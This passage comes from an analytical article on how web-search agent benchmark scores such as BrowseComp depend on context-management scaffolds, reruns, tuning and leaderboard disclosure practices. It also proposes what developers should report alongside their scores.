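| GLM-4.7, listed as unmanaged | 52.0% | 33.8% | −18.2 | 100 |
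| GLM-4.7, best managed | 67.5% | 49.0% | −18.5 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, best managed | 78.6% | 54.0% | −24.6 | 100 |

At first sight the developers look as if they have exaggerated. The sample sizes and settings explain a good part of the difference, though.

DeepSeek-V3.2's unmanaged score was 7.9 points below the published one, slightly more than its 95% margin of about 6.9 points on 200 questions. A gap that large would be uncommon by chance alone, but not extremely rare. Feng and colleagues also reran both models on BrowseComp-ZH and on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and all four scores came within 3.5 points of the published ones. With six comparisons, there is about a one in four chance that at least one falls outside its 95% margin by luck. A hard sample isn't an obvious explanation, because Tongyi-DeepResearch did better than its published score on the same 200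 questions. DeepSeek's own search tools may have been better, or may have suited its model better.

The gain differed less between the two evaluations than the scores did. Discard-all added 16.2 points in DeepSeek's evaluation and 14.5 in the rerun, even though the rerun discarded the history at half the length. Whatever lowered the scores seems to have affected results with and without context management about equally. This is only one pair of results, but it is encouraging for readers who want to know how much context management helps a model, and less so for those who want to rank models.

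The reruns by Xia and colleagues fell further short of the reported scores. Their 100-turn cap can't explain GLM-5's low score without context management, because every one of its runs ended with an answer. The page summariser, search service and judge could all have contributed to the gap, and the margin of error on 100 questions is nearly 10 points. All the models answered the same 100 questions, so a hard sample would have lowered every score, and the low scores across several models are not independent evidence against the developers.

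Mismatched labels may also explain part of GLM-4.7's 18.2-point shortfall. Zhipu masked old results in GLM-5's plain runs. If it did the same for GLM-4.7, the closest match among the reruns is the one that keeps the last three rounds, in which GLM-4.7 scored 42.0%. That would reduce the shortfall to 10.0 points, about the same as GLM-5's.

The cap mattered in the managed runs. About 30% of Qwen3.5's runs ended without an answer even under its best strategy, which hands parts of the search to sub-agents. GLM-5's best rerun score, 60.0%, also comes from using sub-agents, which are not context management in the strict sense. Its best score without them was 54.2%. Zhipu's reported 75.9% comes from a different technique than either score and probably a very different budget, so the 15.9-point difference between 60.0% and 75.9% shows how much a score depends on its setup, not how far Zhipu overstated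 its model.

These reruns are more useful for answering the earlier question of whether GLM-5 improves on GLM-4.7 or only has a better scaffold. With the same scaffold and questions, GLM-5 led by 10.8 points without context management and by 9.6 when recent rounds were kept and older ones summarised. Zhipu's own scores with context management put the lead at 8.4. Both models' BrowseComp scores in the reruns differ from Zhipu's, but the reruns support the improvement it reported.

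### The leaders in late 2026

The best systems' scores are now tightly clustered around 90%. The scores in the table come from the Steel.dev leaderboard as of October 2026, except the multi-agent result for Claude Mythos 5, which comes from a table of Anthropic's figures in R&D World (2026).

| System | Score | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5, multi-agent | 93.3% | Several agents |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | 92.2% | Four agents in parallel |
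| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | One agent, best score at any effort level |
| Kimi K3 | 91.2% | Summary at 300,000 tokens |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% | Summary at 200,000 tokens, budget of 10 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% | One agent |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | One agent, summaries, up to 10 million tokens |

The scores of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol differ by 1.1 points, or about 14 questions. For two independent scores near 91% on the full benchmark, the margin of error on the difference is about 2.2 points. Detecting a one-point difference at that level without pairing the answers would take more than 6,000 questions, about five times as many as BrowseComp has. The order of these four systems could therefore easily be due to chance, even if all four were run with the same settings. The scores are also little evidence that OpenAI's new model searches better than its last one.

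Scores for the same model differ between sources by nearly as much as the leading models' scores differ from each other. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model, gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 87.4%, while Steel.dev lists 88.0%. For Claude Mythos Preview, Steel.dev lists 86.9% and R&D World lists 87.9%. OpenAI's table also uses each model's highest score at any effort level. When several effort levels perform about equally well, the highest score is more likely to be a lucky one, which gives a small advantage to models run at more levels.

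The number of agents makes a larger difference. Claude Mythos 5 gained 5.3 points from working as several agents, and the older Claude Opus 4.8 gained 4.2. GPT-5.6 Sol leads Mythos 5 by 2.4 points when each works as a single agent but trails it by 1.1 when each works as several. The leaderboard ranks Mythos 5 ninth, using its single-agent score, and ranks GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a four-agent system, first.

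AREX-2, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, shows how much the surrounding system can raise a small model's score. With 27 billion parameters, it scored 84.0%, compared with 84.3% for the much larger Claude Opus 4.8 as a single agent. AREX-2's protocol allows up to 1,500 turns per question. The two complete systems perform about equally well on this benchmark, but finding out whether the models are equally good at searching would require running both in the same scaffold with the same budget.

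## Whether a managed score overstates what the model can do

DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 51.4% on BrowseComp without context management and 67.6% with discard-all. If a company released the same weights under a new name and published only the 67.6%, a reader who compared it with DeepSeek's own 51.4% would conclude that the renamed model was much better at search.

The argument that managed scores are inflated generalises this case. Readers take a score published under a model's name as a measure of the model itself. Context management raises the score without changing the model, so readers credit the model with points that come from its scaffold.

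### The case for inflation

*Iris*, a paper from a team that trains search agents, makes this case, noting that context management is worth "more on these benchmarks than most reported differences between systems". In its own BrowseComp results, Iris-mini beats the next best model of its size by 3.4 points and Iris-pro beats its nearest rival by 3.8, while discard-all adds at least 16 points to each. A team with a slightly worse model and a better rule for clearing the history could win either comparison.

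Someone who sees only managed scores can't tell whether a team has found better training data or a better scaffold. That matters to anyone who wants to learn which training methods work, because a competitor can copy a rule for clearing the history but not a trained model. The Iris team is also uneasy about the incentive. Its stated aim is "to train a genuinely capable search agent", and a developer can raise its scores for a long time with more elaborate run-time procedures without getting closer to that aim.

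People do make the mistake that the argument describes, and *Iris* itself contains an example. It credits Iris-pro with "strong intrinsic search capabilities" because the model performs about as well as MiroThinker-H1 and Apodex-1.0-H, two systems that use much heavier computation. The BrowseComp score behind that comparison, 88.6%, comes from runs with discard-all. Without discard-all, Iris-pro scores 72.6%, more than 15 points below both systems.

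But labeling the scores would prevent the mistake, as in "67.6% with discard-all, 51.4% without" for DeepSeek-V3.2. The argument so far is a reason not to publish a managed score alone. It doesn't settle whether the managed score is the wrong measure of the model.

### No scaffold is neutral

We can call the managed score too high only if we have a correct score to compare it with. The unmanaged score, the obvious candidate, also depends on the evaluator's choices. In *ReSum*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested Tongyi-DeepResearch on BrowseComp with five context window sizes and raised the limit on tool calls along with the window size. In the managed runs, a second model summarised the history whenever the window was nearly full.

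| Window (tokens) | Tool calls allowed | Unmanaged | With summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 40 | 27.7% | 34.5% |
| 48,000 | 60 | 32.8% | 38.2% |
| 64,000 | 80 | 36.3% | 40.3% |
| 96,000 | 100 | 39.8% | 41.0% |
| 128,000 | 120 | 42.2% | 44.5% |

The model is the same in every row, but its unmanaged score rises by 14.5 points from the first row to the last, about as much as discard-all adds in many developers' reports. The managed score in the first row (34.5%) is lower than the unmanaged score in the third (42.2%), so if the managed score overstates what the model can do because the scaffold helped, the unmanaged score overstates it more.

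The distinction between managed and unmanaged scores is even less clear on coding benchmarks, because the ordinary scaffold can trim the history. *Step 3.5 Flash* labels its BrowseComp score as managed but not its 51.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. In the Terminal-Bench runs, the scaffold kept only the problem statement and the most recent half of the history whenever the model passed its 256,000-token limit. This happened in 9.4% of the successful runs, so at most about 4.8 of the 51.0 points depend on it. With a tighter cap on the length of each output, switching off the trimming lowered the score from 48.0% to 45.2%.

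There are good reasons to publish unmanaged scores as a common reference, even though the baseline is a convention. If an evaluator fixes the window, the tools and the budget, the gain from context management is a definite quantity, just as differences in degrees Celsius are meaningful although the scale's zero is a convention. That is enough to support the claim in *Iris* that the gain comes from the scaffold. A plain loop with a stated window is also easy for many developers to reproduce. But these reasons don't show that the unmanaged score is the model's true ability, or that every higher score exaggerates it.

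### What the scaffold contributes

Whether the extra points reflect the model's ability depends on what the scaffold contributed. Discard-all adds no information about the question and doesn't guide the search. The model writes every query, reads every page and decides when to answer. The extra points come from more steps and shorter contexts, so the model can answer the questions that the agent answers this way, given enough attempts. But the score would mislead someone who took it as the model's success rate in one continuous attempt.

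This defence has a limit, because with enough attempts even a model that guesses at random will eventually name the right television series. But random guessing gains nothing from the restarts under discard-all, because the agent's first answer is final. The procedure doesn't use the answer key, so a user who didn't know the answer could run it too.

The case that a managed score reflects the model's own ability is much weaker when a different model writes the summaries. Wu and colleagues tested WebSailor-30B, a search agent with a 32,000-token window, on BrowseComp with five summarisers. The agent's weights stayed the same, and whether its score improved depended on the summariser. It scored 12.8% without context management, 12.2% with summaries from Qwen3-30B, and 18.8% with summaries from GPT-OSS-120B.

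*CompactionRL* (Li, Hou et al., 2026) found the same pattern in coding. GLM-4.7-Flash solved 50.5% of 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks when it wrote its own summaries, 49.0% when Qwen3-30B-A3B wrote them and 55.5% when Qwen3.5-27B did. With that many tasks, a five-point difference between independent runs is about one standard error, so this evidence is weaker than it looks. Still, when an outside summariser raises the score, publishing the result under the agent's name alone credits the agent with another model's work.

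### What users get

A managed score may be more useful to people who always run the model with context management, because an unmanaged score measures a setup they don't use. *RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) describes summaries as widely adopted in agent scaffolds. *Qwen3.5*, Alibaba Cloud's February 2026 release post for that model family, says that most search agents built on the model delete older tool results once the results reach a preset total length.

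This supports publishing a score for the scaffold people use, even if another scaffold scores higher. Qwen3.5-397B scored 69.0% on BrowseComp with the deletion rule just described, which the post calls context folding, and 78.6% with discard-all. Based on the post's account of common practice, 69.0% is closer to what a typical user would see. That is uncertain, because the benchmark agents worked within 256,000 tokens, while the hosted version, Qwen3.5-Plus, has a window of a million.

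Discard-all also suits BrowseComp unusually well because each question contains everything the agent needs to start again. When someone spends an hour narrowing down a research request with an assistant, much of the task is in later messages, and a scaffold that kept only the first message would lose it. Discard-all, the technique behind many of the largest reported gains, is therefore probably one of the harder ones to carry over to everyday products.

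### Models trained for managed contexts

Context management doesn't change the model during a benchmark run, but some developers train the model beforehand to work with a shortened history. Part of the managed score then reflects a skill in the model's weights, and the argument that managed scores are inflated doesn't account for this.

*ReSum* separates the two effects better than most studies. It trained two copies of WebSailor agents at each of three sizes, one by ordinary reinforcement learning in runs where the history only grew, and the other in runs with summaries. A run with two summaries, for example, became three training segments, which all received the same reward based on whether the final answer was right. The agent could learn both to continue from a summary and to gather information that would summarise well. Each copy trained on only 1,000 questions. The table gives BrowseComp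 scores.

| Agent | Ordinary training, unmanaged | Ordinary training, with summaries | Trained and tested with summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebSailor-3B | 4.2% | 8.5% | 9.2% |
| WebSailor-7B | 5.8% | 8.5% | 12.3% |
| WebSailor-30B | 14.3% | 15.0% | 18.3% |

For the 30B agent, turning summaries on at test time added 0.7 points, and training the agent to use them added another 3.3. For the 3B agent, turning them on added 4.3 points and training added another 0.7. On GAIA, a set of general-assistant questions, the 30B agent scored 48.5% with summaries whether or not it had been trained to use them. Training can therefore account for most of the gain or very little of it, even within one family of models.

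*CompactionRL* goes further and has the agent write its own summaries, rewarding it for these as well as for its coding. With this training, GLM-4.7-Flash solved 56.0% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, 5.5 points more than the model without it did with summaries switched on. The larger GLM-4.5-Air improved by 6.6 points. Some of this gain would have come from any further training on coding tasks, so the figures are upper limits on what the models learned about summaries. The paper also reports using the method to train GLM-5.2, which has 750 billion parameters. Testing such a model without context management leaves out a skill that its developer deliberately taught it.

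Jiang and colleagues train on a more direct signal. Alongside the usual reward for solving the task, their method rewards summaries that keep the probabilities the agent assigns to its next words close to those it would assign with the whole history. On a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, this added 4.6 points on BrowseComp-Plus and 4.3 on SWE-bench Verified over training on task success alone. The method treats the agent with its full history as the standard to match, but Xia and colleagues found that agents give up partly because their history is full of failed searches. A summary that perfectly preserved the agent's behaviour would also preserve its readiness to give up, though the reward for solving the task presumably counteracts this.

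Training of this kind explains less about the gains from discard-all. The reinforcement learning for the Iris agents removed nothing from the history, yet the agents gained 16 points or more from discard-all at test time. This is probably because an agent whose history has just been deleted is in the same position as one that has just received the question, which its training covered thoroughly. A summary, however, is a kind of text that the model may never have seen in ordinary training. The claim that the skill lies in the weights therefore defends scores obtained with summaries better than scores obtained with discard-all.

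### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Some evaluations test whether a model could help someone do serious harm, for example by breaking into computer systems. Overestimating the model's ability has very different consequences from underestimating it. A score that is too high may lead a developer to add unnecessary safeguards or delay a release, while one that is too low may lead it to release a dangerous model without safeguards. Evaluators therefore put effort into elicitation, or getting the model to show its full ability.

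Suppose a developer decides that a model needs extra safeguards if it solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and the model solves 51% without context management and 68% with it. The model would not get the safeguards based on its unmanaged score. But an attacker who can send text to the model can also choose what history to send, and doesn't need access to the weights to write a rule that clears history. For this purpose, 68% is the more accurate figure, even though a scaffold produced some of it.

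An attacker who has the weights can also train the model to work with summaries. In *ReSum*, training on 1,000 questions raised WebSailor-7B's score with summaries from 9.0% to 12.3% and WebSailor-30B's from 16.0% to 18.3%. An evaluator who tests an open model with summaries but without this training may still underestimate what others could get from it.

Context management doesn't always raise an agent's score. In the experiments by Yi and colleagues, the same kind of summary helped one agent and badly hurt another, and the coding studies found losses as well as gains. A cautious evaluator therefore has to test the model with its full history and with several ways of shortening it, then take the best result seriously. Reporting the highest score from several strategies is misleading in a table that ranks models, but it is close to the right procedure for estimating what a model can do.

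Enough retries, parallel agents and verification steps can raise almost any score, so elicitation needs a limit. A sensible limit is the budget and skill of the people the evaluator is worried about, because a test that spends far more than they could would overstate the danger they pose. Evaluators also can't tell from a high managed score how the danger will change with the next model, because that depends on how much of the result came from the model itself. Scores with and without context management are both useful for forecasting that change.

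### Choosing settings on the test questions

Some practices make a score misleading even if context management counts as part of the agent. The most familiar is to try several settings on the benchmark's own questions and report the one that scores best, whose advantage will be partly luck.

If the settings are equally good, the best of *n* results is expected to exceed the true score by a constant times the standard deviation between runs. The constant is 0.56 for two settings, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. The 3.6 points that Xia and colleagues measured on 100 BrowseComp questions scale to about 2.5 points on 200 questions and 1.0 on the full benchmark.

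| Equally good settings tried | Expected overstatement, 200 questions | Expected overstatement, full benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 points | 0.6 points |
| 5 | 3.0 points | 1.2 points |
| 10 | 3.9 points | 1.6 points |

If one setting really is better, the search will usually find it, and luck will add less to the score. This kind of tuning therefore can't explain gains of 15 or 20 points, but it can easily change which of two closely matched models ranks first.

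This matters most for *GLM-5*. Its developers chose the 32,000-token discard threshold behind its best BrowseComp score, 75.9%, "via parameter search", but don't say which questions they searched on or how many values they tried. If they tried five equally good values on the full benchmark, the expected overstatement would be 1.2 points, slightly more than GLM-5's 1.0-point lead over Kimi K2.5 in the same table. If they searched on other questions, there would be no such bias. They could have done this, because they had built many difficult search questions for training.

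The report also describes the setting inconsistently. The section on context management attributes the 75.9% to combining masking with discards, but the appendix says the managed BrowseComp runs used the same discard-all strategy as DeepSeek-V3.2. Someone who followed the appendix would test a different scaffold.

StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* discards the history at 72,000 tokens on BrowseComp and at 41,000 on BrowseComp-ZH, the Chinese benchmark, which are 28% and 16% of the same context window. The paper calls these thresholds predefined and gives no reason for either value. There may be an innocent reason, since the same content can take a different number of tokens in Chinese. But such specific numbers look like the result of a search, and if StepFun ran one, it is unknown which questions it used.

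Separate thresholds are a problem even if luck plays no part, because a person with a question to research doesn't know which benchmark it resembles and so can't know which threshold to choose. *Iris* calls strategies designed for individual benchmarks "of little practical significance" and uses discard-all on all four of its benchmarks. Running both of StepFun's benchmarks at a single threshold would show how much the separate thresholds contribute to the scores.

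Alibaba Cloud names two context-management strategies for Qwen3.5-397B but doesn't give the threshold for folding or say which questions, if any, the team used to choose that threshold. Qwen's model card repeats the two scores and the descriptions.

*RECAP* uses a cleaner procedure, though in a training setting. It trained on 300 BrowseComp-Plus questions, tested on 150 others, and used a separate validation set of 100 examples to decide how much weight to give the reward for good summaries. This left a small test set, so its 4.6-point improvement on BrowseComp-Plus amounts to about seven questions. Developers who only need to choose a threshold could keep a much larger test set by tuning on 200 of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions and reporting the score on the other 1,066.

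### Reporting the best of several strategies

Choosing between whole strategies is a coarser kind of tuning. With only two options, luck adds little to the higher score, and Qwen3.5's 9.6-point advantage with discard-all over folding is far too large to be luck. The higher score is misleading only if readers compare it with a rival's score from a weaker strategy. Alibaba Cloud avoids this by listing both Qwen3.5 scores side by side in its results table and putting Kimi K2.5's 74.9% in the discard-all position. Qwen3.5 leads that score by 3.7 points with discard-all but would trail it by 5.9 with folding.

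The distinction is easily lost when others repeat the result. Steel.dev's May 2026 ranking placed Qwen3.5-397B 14th with 78.6% and mentioned the lower score, 69.0%, in a note. The lower score would have placed the model joint 23rd.

StepFun compared its strategies on 200 BrowseComp questions and then reported discard-all on the full benchmark, which appears to include those 200. This probably didn't inflate the reported score. Discard-all scored 66.0% on the 200 questions and 69.0% overall, so if the settings were the same, it scored about 69.6% on the other 1,066. If StepFun had chosen it because of a lucky result on the 200, its score on the other questions would tend to be lower. Discard-all also beat the other two ways of shortening the history by at least eight points, and StepFun didn't use its multi-agent system for the headline score, although that system scored even higher.

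Comparisons between developers can still be unfair. A team that tries five strategies and publishes the best result has had more chances to find one that suits its model than a team that copies DeepSeek's rule and runs it once. Readers can't correct for this without knowing how many strategies each team tried.

### Verification and retries under the same label

A score can also rise because the scaffold does more than manage the context. In a retry strategy introduced with the MiroThinker search agents, when an attempt ends without a valid answer, the scaffold summarises what went wrong, adds the summary to the question and starts again. *Iris* tested this on top of discard-all and found that it raised Iris-mini's BrowseComp score by another 3.7 points. The paper excludes retries from its main results because each one requires another full search, and treats the gain as a sign of how much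 aggressive procedures could raise the score.

The boundary between this kind of retry and context management is not sharp. The retry replaces a long history with a short text, as a summary does, and the Iris team acknowledges that one could call it discard-all with a memory of past failures. It differs in that the scaffold acts because an attempt has failed, not because the context is full. Two teams could both write "with context management" in good faith and differ on whether to include such retries.

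*Iris* describes verification steps as going beyond context management and does not use them, but its main table compares its models with XYZ-Aquila, which, according to the team, uses them on BrowseComp-ZH and related benchmarks. The table lists XYZ-Aquila-pro and Iris-pro at 85.1% each on BrowseComp-ZH, under a heading that describes every system as having context management enabled. If XYZ-Aquila's score includes verification, the two models are not equal.

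Other techniques included in a managed score can add as many points as context management. Steel.dev ranked Meituan's LongCat model by its score of 73.1% in Heavy Thinking mode and gave its standard score of 56.6% in a note. If Zhao and colleagues had published only their combined BrowseComp result, from discard-all with an answer check, as a score "with context management", readers would have credited clearing the history with 5.7 points that came from checking the answer.

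## What developers and leaderboards disclose

Readers can account for a verification step, a tuned threshold or a large budget only if the developer discloses it. The table lists the details readers need to interpret a web-search benchmark score obtained with context management, and gives an invented example of a sufficient disclosure for each.

| Detail | Example of a sufficient statement |
|---|---|
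| Technique | Deletes all reasoning, tool calls and results; keeps the question |
| Trigger threshold | 102,400 tokens |
| Context window | 128,000 tokens |
| Budget | 400 rounds per question, counted across restarts; no answer counts as wrong |
| Tools | Named search service, used in October 2026; page reader that returns raw text; sites hosting the answers blocked |
| Judge | Named model and prompt |
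| Agents and attempts | One agent, one attempt, no verification step |
| Cost | Average tokens and dollars per question |
| Unmanaged score | Same tools, window and budget, with the history never shortened |

These statements take little space. LLM Reference, a website that collects published benchmark scores, labels two of its BrowseComp entries "Discard-all@95k", which covers both the technique and the threshold.

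A token budget doesn't show how much a run actually cost. Steel.dev gives a limit of 10 million tokens per question for Claude Opus 5 and a list price of $5 per million input tokens. A question that used the whole budget on uncached input would cost $50, and 1,266 such questions would cost about $63,000. Most questions presumably used far less, but without an average, readers can't tell whether the run that scored 90.8% cost half of that total or a hundredth of it.

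### Recent releases against the checklist

The next table checks nine releases against the main items. MiniMax-M2.1's row follows its developer's model card, and DeepSeek's settings come from its technical report. The other rows rely on what the two leaderboards record about each developer's documents. A dash in those rows means the leaderboards lack the detail, though the developer may have published it.

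| Release | Score | Technique and threshold | Budget | Tools | Judge | Unmanaged score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 92.1% | Summary at 200,000 tokens | 500 steps | – | – | – |
| LongCat-2.5 | 91.9% | Discard-all at 256,000 tokens, plus verification | 1,024 rounds | Search, page reader | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | – | – | – | – | – |
| Kimi K3 | 91.2% | Summary at 300,000 tokens | – | – | – | 90.4% |
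| Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% | Summary at 200,000 tokens | 10 million tokens | Search, page fetching, code execution | Claude Opus 4.7 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.9% | – | – | Search, Python, browser | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 83.4% | Discard-all | 500 steps | – | – | – |
| GLM-5.1 | 79.3% | "With context management" | – | – | – | – |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 62.0% | Keeps first and last five responses, at 30% of the window | – | Those of WebExplorer, a published agent | – | 47.4% |

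Claude Opus 5's entry is the most complete, but it is missing the score obtained without context management. Kimi K3's entry includes that score but almost nothing else. According to LLM Reference, Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot, did not disclose the scaffold or the evaluator. No entry includes a cost per question.

The leaderboards record that GPT-6 Astra's score came from a single agent and is its highest at any effort level, but not whether OpenAI managed the context. GPT-6 Astra leads Kimi K3 by 0.3 points if the fair comparison is with Kimi K3's score with context management, and by 1.1 if it is with the score without. Both differences could be due to chance, but the missing label can matter much more for weaker models.

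Sources disagree on whether GPT-5.2's BrowseComp score of 65.8% was achieved with context management. Steel.dev attributes the score to OpenAI and does not mention context management. StepFun's table lists it among the scores with context management, but the MiniMax-M2.1 model card lists it in the plain BrowseComp row and gives 70.0% with context management. At least one of StepFun and MiniMax has misclassified the score, and the error is large enough to change GPT-5.2's rank.

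### LongCat-2.5's footnote

Meituan released LongCat-2.5 in early November 2026. LLM Reference quotes the model card's BrowseComp footnote, which describes a custom lightweight scaffold with two modules, Verify and Discard-All. The scaffold discards the history at 256,000 tokens and stops after 1,024 rounds. The agent has only two tools, a search tool and "browse_with_goal", which reads pages.

This disclosure is better than most developers', and readers can infer a lot from it. In the invented run from the first section, where each round adds 4,600 tokens, the history would reach 256,000 tokens in round 56, so the cap would allow about 18 full segments. But the page reader's name suggests that it returns only text relevant to the agent's goal. If it cut each page to 1,000 tokens, a segment would last 160 rounds and the cap would allow six. The footnote omits how much of each page the tool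 returns, so readers can't tell whether the 91.9% comes from many short searches or a few very long ones.

The footnote leaves a bigger gap about the Verify module, since it doesn't explain what the module checks or whether a failed check sends the agent back to search. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, much of the gain from a similar combination came from an answer check. LongCat-2.5 probably gained less because it has less room to improve, but its entry includes no score with either or both modules removed.

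The card also warns that scores without an asterisk, which include the BrowseComp score, come from in-house tests and are "indicative only". The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *美团发布新一代大模型LongCat-2.5* (2026), reported the 91.9% as first place without mentioning the warning or any of the settings. LongCat-2.5 came first among the five models in Meituan's comparison, 1.1 points (about 14 questions) ahead of Claude Opus 5. But Kimi K3.1 Pro already had a reported score of 92.1%, and OpenAI's four-agent system had one of 92.2%.

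Progress between versions is harder to judge than rank. LLM Reference lists 79.9% for LongCat-2.0, released four months earlier, and notes that the public text lacks the detail needed to reproduce that score. Some of the 12-point improvement may come from the Verify module or a longer budget.

Meituan was less careful in its earlier documents. The introduction to the *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* cites 73.1% on BrowseComp as evidence that the model leads open models at search. That is the score in Heavy Thinking mode, 16.5 points above the standard score. The introduction describes the mode just beforehand, but the sentence with the score, which people are likely to copy, doesn't mention it.

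### MiniMax's rule and a user's question

MiniMax publishes scores with and without context management in separate rows for seven models. Its stated rule is that when token use exceeds 30% of the context window, the scaffold keeps the first AI response, the last five AI responses "and the tool outputs", and discards everything else.

In *Browsecomp Reproducibility*, GitHub user panademo, who wanted to reproduce the scores, asked MiniMax whether this means all the tool outputs and whether the system message and original question stay. The user also requested the code. No answer from MiniMax appears under the question.

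The two readings describe very different scaffolds. In a 128,000-token window, the invented run passes the 30% mark in round 9, at 42,600 tokens. If the scaffold keeps only the tool results for the six retained responses, the history shrinks to 28,800 tokens, and the agent can take three more rounds before the next cut. If the scaffold keeps every tool result, the history shrinks only to 40,800 tokens, still above the threshold. The rule would then apply in every round, removing 600 tokens of old reasoning while each new result added 4,000. In that case, about 30 rounds would fit in the window, compared with 27 without context management.

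Three extra rounds could hardly explain MiniMax-M2.1's 14.6-point gain, so MiniMax probably kept only the recent results, though deleting old reasoning might also make an agent less likely to give up. Anyone trying to reproduce the 62.0% score would have to build both versions and see which came closer.

MiniMax also states in the card that all the BrowseComp scores come from WebExplorer's agent framework, with minor changes to the tool descriptions, but the scores for DeepSeek-V3.2, 51.4% and 67.6%, are identical to those DeepSeek published. DeepSeek got the higher score with discard-all at 80% of the context window. A rerun with different tools and a different context-management rule would be very unlikely to match both figures to the decimal. MiniMax most likely copied them, in which case the card's footnote on context management doesn't apply to every number in its row.

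### An audit of twelve benchmark papers

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) began *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* with two reports whose scores for the same model on SWE-bench Verified differed by about ten points. They spent an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code and still couldn't decide which to cite. The scores came from different scaffolds, and the maintainers had since changed which version of the official scaffold carried the release label.

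They then scored the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks and four older, static ones, in which a model answers without using tools. Each paper, together with its public code repository, received 0, 0.5 or 1 in up to five fields. The table shows the averages.

| Field | What it covers | Agent benchmarks | Static benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | Version, subset of tasks, grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
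| Scaffold | Version, prompt, tools, stopping rule, software environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Inference settings | Model, sampling, attempts, date | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, time or money | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failure breakdown | Number of failures of each kind | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Mean | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers reported the cost of running the models. Moghadasi and Ghaderi speculate that cost figures would make the results look more expensive than researchers would like. They found no false statements, and every score of zero reflected an omission, typically of something that nobody had asked the researchers to report.

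The gap between 0.38 and 0.66 is less reliable than the individual findings. The scaffold field, which only the agent papers have, raises their mean slightly, from 0.36 to 0.38, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that it lowers it. They also seem to apply two standards to the cost field. The paper for MBPP, a static coding benchmark, received full marks for reporting training computation, while the SWE-bench paper received zero despite reporting training time. If MBPP had also received zero, the static average would fall from 0.66 to 0.59.

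One auditor scored the papers in a single pass, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi expect that another could reasonably change two or three scores. For two of the agent benchmarks, the auditor had only the paper's abstract and the code repository's documentation. The audit covers twelve papers, too few to represent the field. All of them introduce benchmarks, so the audit doesn't measure how well developers describe the runs behind their release announcements.

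Another limitation is that its scaffold field has entries for the scaffold's version and stopping rule but not for how the scaffold handles a long history. If the code is public, the version number is enough, because anyone can look up how that version does it. For a private scaffold such as Meituan's, outsiders could not find this out from the version number.

### How leaderboards handle mixed conditions

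Steel.dev ranks all scores in one list, with or without context management, and explains the conditions in notes. In its May 2026 guide, it tells readers to compare scores only when "tool access, context policy, and attempt policy are aligned", but it doesn't follow that advice in the ranking on the same page. It placed MiniMax-M2.1 28th, using its 62.0% with context management, and DeepSeek-V3.2 41st, using its 51.4% without. In MiniMax's own model card, DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 4.0 points higher than MiniMax-M2.1 without context management and 5.6 points higher with it. DeepSeek-V3.2's managed score would have put it 25th.

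Steel.dev ranks DeepSeek-V3.2 by a lower score, and its note on the model leaves out the higher one. For most other systems with several scores, such as GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5, the site ranks them by the highest and mentions a lower one in the notes. A developer's position can therefore depend on which of its scores Steel.dev picked up.

Sample size is treated the same way. A system from the company Parallel ranked 35th, with 58.0% on a fixed set of 100 questions. The 95% margin of error on that score is 9.7 points either way, which covers ranks from about 25th to 47th. The guide also says that marking the answers requires no judge model. Several developers use one anyway, but few of the notes identify it.

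The October version of the leaderboard has classes for model size and for open or closed weights, so readers can filter by either, but context management is still recorded in the free-text notes. The notes do help readers trace a score's source. Claude Fable 5's 88.0%, for instance, comes from an announcement by a competitor, Thinking Machines, and Steel.dev describes it as a third-party measurement. Claude Mythos 5 has the same score in Anthropic's own document. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes them as one model with different safeguards, as with earlier models in the class. The 88.0% may therefore be Anthropic's figure for Mythos 5 under another name, and not an independent check.

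LLM Reference has a field for the scaffold, but it reads "Not recorded" in 23 of the site's top 25 BrowseComp entries. Only seven of the 25 mention context management anywhere. The DeepSeek-V4-Flash entry doesn't, although DeepSeek ran that model with discard-all, so a missing mention doesn't show that a score was obtained without context management. The site does better with Kimi K3, where it records scores both with and without context management and warns readers, "do not conflate the variants".

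LLM Reference also has a separate table, *BrowseComp Single*, that excludes multi-agent systems and runs with extra computation. It contains two models, compared with 41 in the main table. The higher score, 84.4%, matches GPT-5.5, whose entries list no context setting, and the lower, 84.3%, matches Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic ran with summaries. The table may therefore compare a score obtained with context management to one obtained without it, but splitting it again would leave one model in each part.

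A leaderboard can avoid differences in how developers handle the history by running the models itself. The programmer Simon Willison describes a February 2026 update to SWE-bench's "Bash Only" leaderboard, for which the maintainers ran the current generation of models in a single small scaffold. The resulting ranking applies only to that scaffold.

HAL, a leaderboard from Princeton University, reports cost as well as accuracy. Its page for *Browser-Use*, a scaffold for web browsing, lists model, accuracy and cost separately. It also marks the runs that no other run beats on accuracy or cost without doing worse on the other. But in October 2026, a notice on HAL's page for *Online Mind2Web*, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, warned that its costs and token counts were too high because the software had counted some model responses twice. The costs also don't account for the discount for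 cached text, which an agent can lose when its history is shortened. HAL has stopped adding new models while its team works on measuring reliability.

### Proposals for better reporting

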